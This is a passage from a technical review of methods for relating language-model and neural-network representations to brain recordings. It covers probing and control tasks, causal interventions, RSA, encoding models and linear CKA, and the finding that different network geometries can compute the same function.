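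A decoder's expressivity affects any claim about where in a network a property is found. If each layer depends only on the one before, no layer can contain information about the input that the previous layer lacked. A decoder of unlimited complexity could therefore find in the first layer anything it finds in the last. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from the retina's activity even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. A report that a property "emerges" in layer 8 can only mean that a decoder of a given complexity can first find it there.

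| Research goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the activations can predict the property at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Find out which of two sets of features describes the system better | Encoder | Can be unlimited, if the sets are comparable in complexity |
| Choose the activity to alter in an experiment | Either | No particular limit |
| Find out whether the next stage of processing could easily use the property | Decoder | Only what the next stage could compute |
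| Discover how the system organises the property | Either | The simpler the better, because the function is the hypothesis |

Researchers usually take "what the next stage could compute" to mean a linear function. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, as are many computations within neurons.

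Asking which of several language models best matches the brain falls under the second goal, because each model is treated as a set of features. By this reasoning, an encoding model is the better choice, since two language models' features might be equally easy to decode from a brain region even if one set explains much more of the region's activity.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The risk that a flexible probe memorises its labels, mentioned earlier, is greatest when the activations identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They then defined

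selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018, with these results:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

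The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network learns nonsense nearly as well as it learns the real task. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses them.

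Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything that helps with random labels. Activations usually do contain the word's identity, which is all the control task requires.

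Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). A large gap between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task is evidence against pure memorisation. A small gap is harder to interpret, since it may reflect either the probe's power or how clearly the activations identify each word.

Even a simple linear probe can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a probe is meant to score restaurant reviews for good service. Let T be 1 if the service was good and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if the food was good and 0 if not. If the probe actually computes T + 0.5N, reviews of good service score 1 or 1.5 and reviews of bad service score 0 or 0.5. The probe separates the two groups perfectly, but its score also depends on the quality of the food.

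Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested whether probes trained to detect opinions of service also respond to opinions of food in two 2024 language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In 90% of the training reviews, food and service were both good or both bad. Nine of the Qwen probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. When people rewrote reviews to reverse only the opinion of the food, the service scores from these nine probes shifted by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

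Training on reviews in which food and service were unrelated removed most of the effect. Choosing probes by how well they did on reviews where the two differed also helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. Both remedies work only if the researcher has thought of the rival property. RSA can confuse properties in the same way, but a probe gives a score for each review, so the researcher can edit a review to find out what changes the score.

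### Whether the system uses the property

A property can be decodable from activations that have no effect on what the model does. To test for this, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the approach of Elazar and colleagues, who trained a linear probe, removed the directions that it relied on, and measured the change in the model's performance. If u is a vector of length one along the probe's weights and h is the activation pattern, removing that direction gives

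h′ = h − (u·h)u.

Every pattern now has the same position along u, so the probe can no longer tell the classes apart. If the model's performance doesn't get worse, the model probably wasn't relying on that direction. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model relied on the property.

Interventions can also support a probing result. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a 2021 method called AlterRep, which changes activations so that they encode a different value of a property. Researchers used it to alter what BERT encoded about where relative clauses begin and end. The change affected BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in a way consistent with English grammar, which is evidence that BERT used the information.

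In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B affect the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

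The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. The features evidently influence the answer, but removing them didn't make the model more honest.

An intervention may change the target property only partly, or it may change other properties too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures both problems. Completeness, C, is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, S, is how far it leaves other properties unchanged (a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S). Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and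 a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions tend to do more unintended damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the target property. Newer methods may do better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama-3-8B, but it uses a second probe to measure whether the property has changed, so the result depends on that probe's accuracy.

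Some representations can be decoded but not used to control the model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that, in a Gemma model that answered with numbers, a linear readout of a representation succeeded but steering the same representation failed. The paper leaves open whether this holds for other tasks and models.

RSA doesn't show that a system uses the information it represents either, but a probe at least identifies a direction that researchers can remove to test this. Ivanova and colleagues caution that researchers can't usually alter a brain as precisely as a network, so most evidence of this kind concerns the model rather than the brain. They also caution that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer may impair a model that actually processes parts of speech several layers later.

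### Many models decode about equally well

If very different models all match the brain data, a good match is weak evidence of what the brain is doing. Gauthier and Ivanova argued this using fMRI recordings of people reading 384 sentences. They used seven models that turn sentences into vectors, each built for a different task, such as translating into French, finding the image that fits a caption, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each person and model, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the model's vectors from the fMRI data. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to each prediction and recorded the rank of the correct sentence. Guessing would give an average rank of about 192.

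All the models except one, trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, did better than chance. The best had an average rank of about 100, and the top four didn't differ significantly. Nobody would conclude that the readers were translating the sentences and looking for matching images at the same time. The top four models could also predict one another's vectors fairly well, so they probably succeeded because of information they shared. (The absence of a significant difference doesn't show that they were equally good, however.)

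Gauthier and Ivanova recommended models that specify a particular task and mechanism. Their example was a 2008 study of vision by Kay and colleagues, who built their encoding model from the kind of filters that earlier work had found in early visual cortex. The model's success supported a claim about how the brain computes its representation of an image. Gauthier and Ivanova also recommended dividing the features into sets and measuring how much of the brain response each set explains, which requires an encoding model.

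Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, followed up by training copies of BERT further on different tasks. The architecture stayed fixed, so any difference in decoding had to come from the task. The brain data came from eight people reading the same 384 sentences. Gauthier and Levy compressed about 200,000 voxels per person to 256 dimensions and fitted ridge regressions with nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of splits chooses λ and an outer round tests the result.

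Training BERT on four standard tasks, including answering questions and recognising paraphrases, made decoding worse on average than with the original BERT. Decoding improved most clearly with a task the researchers designed themselves, in which they shuffled the words within each paragraph and trained BERT to fill in missing words. The shuffling left little need for BERT to track sentence structure.

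To find out what had changed, they then used a probe to reconstruct each sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its word vectors, after a fitted linear transformation. The probe's accuracy fell steadily as BERT trained on shuffled text, though it stayed above that of a baseline that ignores context. The models that best matched the brain data had thus lost much of their syntactic information.

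This answers part of the objection. The same recordings that couldn't separate the top four models in 2018 did separate versions of a single model, and a probe suggested why. But the task that gave the best result was filling gaps in scrambled paragraphs, which is unlike ordinary reading. Gauthier and Levy didn't conclude that the brain ignores syntax. They thought fMRI might be too slow to pick up much of it, a linear decoder might miss it, or people asked only to read sentences and think about their meaning might not have processed them very deeply.

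## The case that the methods measure related quantities

RSA and learned mappings measure related quantities. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) showed in *Representational models* that RSA, encoding models and a third method, pattern component modelling, all depend on the same summary of the data. That summary also determines how well a decoder can recover any property of the items. Later work showed that linear CKA, a close relative of RSA, measures how well linear decoders trained on two systems agree on average. But methods that depend on the same summary can give very different scores.

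### The second moment

Let X be a system's items-by-channels matrix without noise, with N items and P channels. The shared summary is the second moment of the activity profiles,

G = XXᵀ / P,

which is a table with a row and a column for each item. Each entry is the inner product of two items' activity patterns (the sum of their products, channel by channel) divided by the number of channels.

Two features describe the words dog, dogs, car and cars: animacy, a = (1, 1, −1, −1), and grammatical number, b = (1, −1, 1, −1). If system X has two channels, 3a and b, its patterns for the four words are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The inner product of the first two patterns is 9 − 1 = 8, so their entry in G is 8/2 = 4, and every diagonal entry is 10/2 = 5.

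The squared distance between items i and j, divided by the number of channels, is

Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼⱼ.

For dog and dogs this gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. A researcher can also calculate G from the squared distances by placing the origin at the average pattern. An RDM of squared Euclidean distances therefore contains the same information as G, except for how far each pattern lies from a baseline such as rest.

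G also determines decodability. Let z be any property, written as one number per item. The vector Xᵀz adds up the patterns, each multiplied by its item's value of z, so for animacy it is the sum of the animal patterns minus the sum of the vehicle patterns. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, the best linear decoder reads along this vector, and its signal strength depends on the vector's squared length, which is P times

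zᵀGz.

In system X this quantity is 72 for animacy and 8 for number, so the signal for animacy is nine times as strong. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear decoders. A decoder that can tell every pair of items apart can recover any property by looking up each item's value, and G determines how well it can tell them apart.

### How the three methods use it

Pattern component modelling uses G directly, whereas RSA uses it through the distances. It treats each channel's activity profile as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the model's predicted G plus noise, then calculates how probable the data are under each model. This calculation averages over all possible feature weights and fits only the signal and noise strengths.

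The connection to encoding models is less obvious. Suppose a researcher predicts the brain responses Y as XW, where X now holds a language model's activations. If Ω is the second moment of the weights, the predicted second moment of the brain responses is

XΩXᵀ.

Ordinary regression does not constrain Ω and tests only whether the brain's activity profiles lie in the space that the model's features span. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that a model with as many independent features as items spans the whole space, so all such models make identical predictions when trained and tested on the same items.

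Ridge regression does make an assumption about Ω, because penalising squared weights is equivalent to assuming beforehand that they come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the penalty is the same for every unit, Ω is proportional to the identity matrix and the predicted second moment is proportional to XXᵀ. The researcher therefore starts by assuming that the brain has the same geometry as the language model, which is also what standard RSA tests. With enough data, the fitted weights can depart from this assumption. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte conclude that the penalty is part of the hypothesis under test. On this view, rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting, as many researchers do, changes the hypothesis.

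The ridge formula from the previous section shows the connection in another way. The weights (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY are equal to

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y,

so the predicted response to a new sentence depends on the language model only through inner products between sentences. Two language models with the same inner products will get the same ridge encoding score, even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

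A good encoding score therefore doesn't single out one set of features, because infinitely many sets, with suitable penalties, predict the same G. Researchers often colour a map of the cortex by the feature that best predicts each voxel, but a rotated set of features could fit equally well and produce a very different map.

### What the second moment leaves out

G doesn't show how a system divides information among its channels. Mixing system X's channels into (3a + b)/√2 and (3a − b)/√2 rotates the patterns without changing any distance. A neuron connected only to the second channel could read grammatical number before the rotation, but would need both channels afterwards. The decoding results therefore assume that whatever reads the activity has access to all of it.

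The second moment of the voxels can also differ from that of the neurons, because each voxel averages over nearby neurons. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) criticises both encoding models and RSA on this point. A realistic encoding model would use positive weights concentrated on a small patch of the model, but the usual Gaussian assumption allows positive and negative weights anywhere. Ordinary RSA does not account for the averaging.

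### Linear CKA as an average over decoders

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's result concerns how well a decoder can work in one system. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, compared decoders across two systems. Let X and Y hold two systems' responses to the same N items, with the mean of every column subtracted. For a target z, they choose the weights w that maximise

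(1/N) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀQw.

The first term rewards a readout Xw that goes up and down with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix Q determines what it penalises. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1/N)Xᵀz = Qw, so the best weights are

w = (1/N) Q⁻¹Xᵀz.

Multiplying by X gives the readout itself, which is

Xw = Kₓz, where Kₓ = (1/N) XQ⁻¹Xᵀ.

The same steps for Y, with its own penalty matrix, give the readout Kᵧz. A natural measure of agreement is the inner product of the two readouts,

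zᵀKₓKᵧz.

This measures agreement about one target. To average over targets, suppose that z is random, that its values for different items are uncorrelated, and that each value has a mean square of 1. Written out, the expression is a sum of terms zᵢzⱼ multiplied by entries of KₓKᵧ. Terms with i ≠ j average to 0, and terms with i = j average to the diagonal entries. The average agreement is therefore the sum of the diagonal, or trace:

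Tr(KₓKᵧ).

The last step divides by the average agreement of each system with itself, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

Tr(KₓKᵧ) / √(Tr(KₓKₓ) · Tr(KᵧKᵧ)).

If Q is λI, the penalty applies only to the squared weights and Kₓ is XXᵀ divided by a constant. The constant cancels, so the score is exactly linear CKA. In this case Kₓ is also proportional to the second moment G, so linear CKA compares the two systems' second moments entry by entry.

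Other penalties produce other familiar measures. Let C = XᵀX/N be the covariance of the channels. Setting Q = C penalises the size of the readout and ignores the size of the weights. The score then comes from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of channels in each system so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible, then repeats this with new sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two systems with the same number of channels, the score is the average of the squared correlations. Setting Q = C + λI gives ridge regression, whose score is close to that of CCA when λ is small and close to that of linear CKA when λ is very large.

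The decoders behind linear CKA therefore differ from those researchers usually train. They correspond to ridge regression with a very large penalty, which makes each channel's weight proportional to its covariance with the target, so the decoder depends largely on high-variance channels. The average also weights all targets equally, so an arbitrary number for each sentence, similar to the arbitrary labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, counts as much as a real property such as tense. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, Tr(KₓK_zKᵧ), in which K_z describes which targets matter and how they are related.

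### Where RSA fits in

Linear CKA equals the whitened cosine for ordinary distances when the measurement noise is independent and equally large for all items. In Diedrichsen and colleagues' explanation, the errors in the separate entries of G are uncorrelated under such noise when there are no true differences between items. The errors in the distances are correlated only because different distances share entries of G. Whitening removes these correlations, which leaves a comparison of the two second moments.

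Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, derived linear CKA from squared-distance RDMs without considering noise. Subtracting the row and column means from each full RDM and then taking the cosine similarity between the two gives linear CKA. Without this centring, the cosine similarity can be misleadingly high. In Williams's example with three items, it is about 1/3, although linear CKA is 0.

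The equivalence extends to some nonlinear versions. If a researcher defines the similarity of two patterns as exp(−distance²/ℓ), the corresponding dissimilarity rises with distance and then levels off, much like the transformed distances that Lin proposed. Williams's argument doesn't cover RSA with a rank correlation, which is common in comparisons with human judgements.

### What the average hides

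Suppose a second system, Y, has the channels a and 3b. It represents the same two features as X, but gives more variance to grammatical number than to animacy. A linear decoder without a penalty reads both features perfectly from either system. The squared distances, however, are very different:

| Pairs | Differ in | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–dogs, car–cars | Number | 4 | 36 |
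| dog–car, dogs–cars | Animacy | 36 | 4 |
| dog–cars, dogs–car | Both | 40 | 40 |

The Pearson correlation between these RDMs is −0.32, and linear CKA is 0.22. With λ = 1 and each target scaled to length one, the animacy readout from X is 9 times the target and the readout from Y equals the target, so their inner product is 9. For number the sizes are reversed, so the product is again 9. Neither system carries any other target, so the total is 18. Each system's agreement with itself is 81 + 1 = 82, so CKA is 18/82, or 0.22.

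The two readouts of animacy differ only in size, and so do the two readouts of number. Normalising the agreement separately for each feature would make both scores 1. CCA also gives 1. Ridge decoders give 0.85 when λ is 1 and 0.37 when λ is 10, so the choice of penalty alone can move the score across most of the range from 0.22 to 1.

Linear CKA is also about 0.22 for a quite different pair of systems, one with the channels 2.1a and b and the other with only b. The second system contains no information about animacy, so no decoder could recover it. As with a low RSA score, a linear CKA of 0.22 alone doesn't show whether a feature is missing or just less prominent.

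The low score reflects a real difference, because animacy is much easier to read from X than from Y when the channels are equally noisy. That difference matters if the researcher cares how prominent the features are, rather than only which ones are present. A researcher with a specific property in mind can calculate the agreement for that property alone instead of using the average, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons based on a hypothesis.

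### Between fixed RSA and unrestricted regression

Several methods lie between unweighted RSA and a regression that can use any weights. They differ in how far the fit can change the model's geometry before scoring. The table lists them from least to most flexible, with each one's score for predicting Y from X, assuming no noise.

| Method | What the fit can change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed RSA | Nothing in the geometry | −0.32 |
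| Procrustes rotation | The orientation of the patterns, but no distances | 0.60 |
| Reweighted RSA | The prominence of features chosen beforehand | 1.00 |
| Encoding-based RSA | Any linear mixture of channels, scored on distances | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted linear regression | Any linear mixture of channels, scored on responses | 1.00 |

The methods use different scales, so a score of 0.60 from one isn't equivalent to 0.60 from another. Even within fixed RSA, the choice of comparator makes a large difference. For the same two RDMs, Pearson's correlation is −0.32, Spearman's is 0.50 and the uncentred cosine is 0.65.

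Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one system's patterns to bring them as close as possible to the other's. If one system has fewer channels, the researcher first adds channels of zeros to it. Here X is already as close as it can get, so it stays unchanged. The remaining squared distance is 32, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 80 (the worst possible result), so the score in the table is 1 − 32/80 = 0.60.

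This method fits a rotation, which can't stretch anything, so it can't make a poor match between two geometries look good. It would be much further down the table if the order depended on the number of fitted parameters, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528, far more than a reweighting of 12 layers. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed that the Procrustes distance is a simple transformation of Bures similarity, a measure with no fitted mapping. The distance is also stricter than the average over decoders, because a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders' readouts are similar, but similar readouts guarantee a small distance only if the differences between the systems lie in a few dimensions.

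Reweighted RSA describes the brain's RDM as a weighted sum of simpler RDMs, usually with no negative weights:

D = ω₁D₁ + ω₂D₂ + …

Each component might come from a feature or a layer of a language model. For the four words, the animacy RDM has distances of 0, 4 and 4 for the three rows of pairs in the earlier table, and the number RDM has 4, 0 and 4. System X corresponds to weights of 9 and 1, and system Y to weights of 1 and 9. Fitting X's weights to Y therefore raises the correlation between their RDMs from −0.32 to 1. Pattern component modelling can fit weights for components of G in the same way. *Variational Representational Similarity Analysis (vRSA) for M/EEG* (2025) applies a similar method to EEG and MEG, with separate components for the hypothesised effects and for noise.

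Reweighting works here because the researcher already knows the right features. Suppose the researcher instead reweighted the mixed channels from earlier, (3a + b)/√2 and (3a − b)/√2. Each channel separates dog from car more than dog from dogs, so no positive weights can reverse the order, and the correlation with Y stays negative. The units of a language model may well mix features in this way, so reweighting them individually could fail even if the model contains the right features.

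Encoding-based RSA can handle such mixtures. The researcher fits an encoding model, predicts the brain's responses to held-out items, computes an RDM from the predictions, and compares it with the measured one. Unrestricted regression uses the same kind of fit but scores the predicted responses directly. The two scores can differ when the regression includes a penalty. With ridge regression and λ = 1, fitted and scored on all four words, the predicted channels are 0.9a and 1.5b instead of a and 3b. Each still correlates perfectly with the measured channel, so the usual encoding score is 1. But the RDMs correlate at 0.97, because the penalty shrank the second channel more than the first and so changed the relative sizes of the distances.

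### What "complementary" can mean

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call encoding models, pattern component modelling and RSA complementary parts of one toolkit. In their simulations, all three worked about equally well for choosing between models when the researchers used suitable penalties and allowed for correlated errors. But they recommend the methods for different purposes. An encoding model can map features voxel by voxel, while RSA produces distances that are easy to inspect. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), RSA also naturally handles noise correlated between channels, which encoding models usually don't account for because they predict each channel separately.

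The methods can be complementary in the sense that they use the same data to answer different questions. Fixed RSA tests whether two systems give the same features the same prominence. Unrestricted regression tests whether one system's features are enough to predict the other's responses, however prominent those features are. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) adds that the better method may depend on how the responses arise. Regression closely matches responses that are linear combinations of the stimulus features, but some neural and behavioural responses may be transformations of the geometry.

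If a language model does well on both RSA and ridge regression with the same sentences and scans, both results partly reflect the same inner products, and a confound that affects those inner products can raise both scores. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't amount to two independent confirmations. Disagreement can be more informative. A high regression score with a low RSA score suggests that the model and the scans contain the same information in different proportions, which a researcher can check by reweighting the model's features and testing the result on new items.

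## The case that neither kind of score shows shared computation

A language model and a brain region could contain the same information but use it differently. They could also do the same thing with very differently arranged activity. Sceptics argue that either possibility rules out inferring shared computation from a high score, whether the score comes from RSA or a learned mapping. Gauthier and Ivanova's decoding results were an early sign of the problem, since models built for unrelated tasks matched the same brain data about equally well. Later researchers have studied it in small artificial networks whose computations they know exactly.

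### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed about the simplest network that has an internal representation. An input x produces a hidden layer h = W₁x, which produces an output W₂h. With no nonlinear steps, the whole network computes

y = W₂W₁x.

The output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, so it stays the same if we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q. But each hidden pattern h becomes Qh, and Q can stretch the patterns as well as rotate them.

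Systems X and Y from the previous section could be the hidden layers of two networks that receive the animacy a and the grammatical number b of the words dog, dogs, car and cars, and output both unchanged. One network multiplies a by 3 on the way into the hidden layer and divides it by 3 on the way out, so its hidden channels are 3a and b, as in system X. The other does the same with b, which gives system Y. The two networks compute the same function, which fits their perfect regression score but not their RDM correlation of −0.32.

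Regression fails in the opposite case, where two networks have the same representation but use it differently. Both could have system X as their hidden layer, while one outputs only animacy and the other only grammatical number. RSA and regression would both give them a perfect score, even though they do unrelated things.

Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that solves a given task, for any training data, and identified four classes of solution. All four reach the lowest possible training error but differ in what else they minimise. In the table, H contains the hidden activations for all the training items, and the double bars again stand for a sum of squares.

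| Class | What else it minimises | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solution | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall function | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

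In the two fixed classes, the hidden patterns can still rotate or reflect, but the distances between them cannot change. The researchers illustrated the difference with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. One general solution arranged the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant while the network still gave the right answers. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar patterns. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the patterns reflected both the hierarchy and similarities among the inputs.

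They then let networks from the last three classes wander randomly among the available solutions and compared the hidden layers. Linear predictions were slightly better on average when two networks computed the same function, but the class of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares networks predicted other networks best, because their hidden layers also carry input information that the task doesn't need. Networks from the fixed classes predicted the least-squares networks poorly for the same reason.

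RSA scores involving a least-squares network rose and fell unpredictably, even though its function never changed. Scores between networks with a fixed geometry stayed constant, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function. A fixed geometry therefore makes RSA scores stable, but it doesn't make them a direct measure of shared function.

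### Which kind of noise matters

Braun and colleagues considered robustness to noise as a reason a network might end up in one of the fixed classes. Noise in the input increases the expected error in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖². This depends only on the product W₂W₁, so robustness to input noise doesn't constrain the hidden arrangement. Neither does good performance on new data, which also depends only on the product.

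Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so it does more damage when W₂ is large. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activity, so it does more damage when H is large. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error rises with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

which is exactly what the minimum representation-norm solution minimises.

For the four words, let the hidden channels be pa and qb. The sum is then

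4p² + 1/p² + 4q² + 1/q².

System X has p = 3 and q = 1, which gives a total of 41.1. System Y has the same total. The minimum is 8, when p² and q² are both 1/2. Input noise has the same effect on error in all three networks. Noise in the weights therefore favours a network that gives animacy and number equal prominence, as the output does. If the task were to output 9a and b instead, noise in the weights would favour the proportions of system X.

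Nonlinear networks can also behave the same way with different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for each training image stayed the same, which is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical. But changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weights, could also give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to the task. Most of these additions made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

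### How training shapes the geometry

The elephants show what is possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied networks simply trained to do several things at once. The resulting geometries, though far from arbitrary, depended on more than what the networks computed.

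In one experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and learned to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network eventually reported both without error on new data. Yet the easy feature explained much more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it.

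The gap narrowed when the researchers taught the network the hard feature first, but the easy feature still dominated. There are also more ways to represent a hard feature. When the researchers counted all the information about its four inputs, and not only whether their sum was odd, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

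The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. Shifting the activations along that feature's direction reversed the network's outputs for it without affecting those for the easy feature. Reversing the outputs took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one. In wav2vec2, by contrast, a property with little variance might have been decodable but unused.

Lampinen and colleagues then ran RSA on networks trained to compute different pairs of features. By RSA, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features. A researcher who knew only the RSA scores would have grouped the networks wrongly. The results were much the same with cosine distances instead of Euclidean ones.

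No fixed correction would solve this, because the bias can change direction. In a task with one object per image, colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for most variance in some image-recognition networks. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape accounted for most, although it was the slowest to learn. With three objects per image and a different set of questions, the ResNets were also biased towards colour and texture.

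Lampinen and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that simple features may also account for most of the variance in brain responses. A model could then explain most of that variance by matching those features while missing the more complex processing that researchers care about. They add that brains may learn differently from models and have to save energy, which could change the bias toward simple features.

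### Two brain areas, one score

A similar problem arises when one model predicts several parts of the brain. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) begins with two kinds of retinal cell. A small light in the centre of the area both cells respond to makes an on-centre cell fire more and an off-centre cell fire less. If their responses to the light's brightness x are x and −x, an encoding model fits both perfectly, with weights of 1 and −1. The difference in response between any two flashes is also the same size in both cells, so their RDMs are identical.

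Toneva and colleagues' solution is to fit an encoding model to one area and test its predictions on another. If Ŷ₁ is the prediction for the first area and Y₂ is the measured response of the second, they define

zone generalisation = corr(Ŷ₁, Y₂).

For the two retinal cells this is −1, although each has a perfect encoding score.

They also simulated two people with two brain areas each, and varied how similarly the two areas responded to the stimulus. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average encoding score hardly changed as the areas' responses diverged, while zone generalisation fell. Standard RSA between each area and the stimulus features didn't detect the divergence either. The RSA result is limited because the researchers didn't compare the two areas' RDMs directly. That comparison would probably reveal areas that respond to different features, though it would still miss the opposite responses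 of the retinal cells.

Zone generalisation can miss differences that come from parts of the stimulus the model doesn't represent. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which takes the activity in one area that the other area can't predict and checks whether that activity is consistent across people. If it is, the stimulus must be driving it.

They applied both measures to fMRI from 90 people who watched an hour of film clips and 6 who watched a whole film. Features from the language model ELMo significantly predicted activity in 34 language regions in both groups, but some pairs of these regions generalised poorly to each other. For example, ELMo predicted both the left posterior temporal gyrus and the left angular gyrus, but the language it captured affected them differently. The classification of any one pair is provisional, because the cut-offs came from the simulations and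 differences in noise between regions can also affect the scores. Even so, finding that a language model predicts most of the language network doesn't show that those regions all do the same thing, or which of them the model resembles.

### Comparing a model with another brain

In response, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Alan Turing's original test required a machine's behaviour to pass for a person's. Theirs also requires a model's internal activity to match a brain's as closely as one brain's activity matches another's.

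The researcher first chooses a measure, such as RSA or regression, and uses it to calculate the distance between every pair of brains. The researcher then calculates the distance from the model to each brain and compares the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. The researcher also has to correct the scores for measurement noise.

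Some models already come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between individuals in common data sets from monkey and human visual cortex, and nearly as much in mouse visual cortex. Models remain far below that consistency in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, and RSA shows a clear gap for human hearing. They say models have yet to match brains this well in language, too.

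However, passing the test may not mean much, because even a poor model could pass if there are few participants or the recordings are noisy. Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too lenient and recommend richer data sets and several measures. A model can also beat the brain-to-brain score by resembling an average brain, which is less noisy than any individual one.

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to 47 vision models. The brain data came from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos during fMRI. For each of 19 visual regions, the researchers chose each model's best layer using 1,000 videos and tested it on another 102. They scored the models with both RSA and ridge regression.

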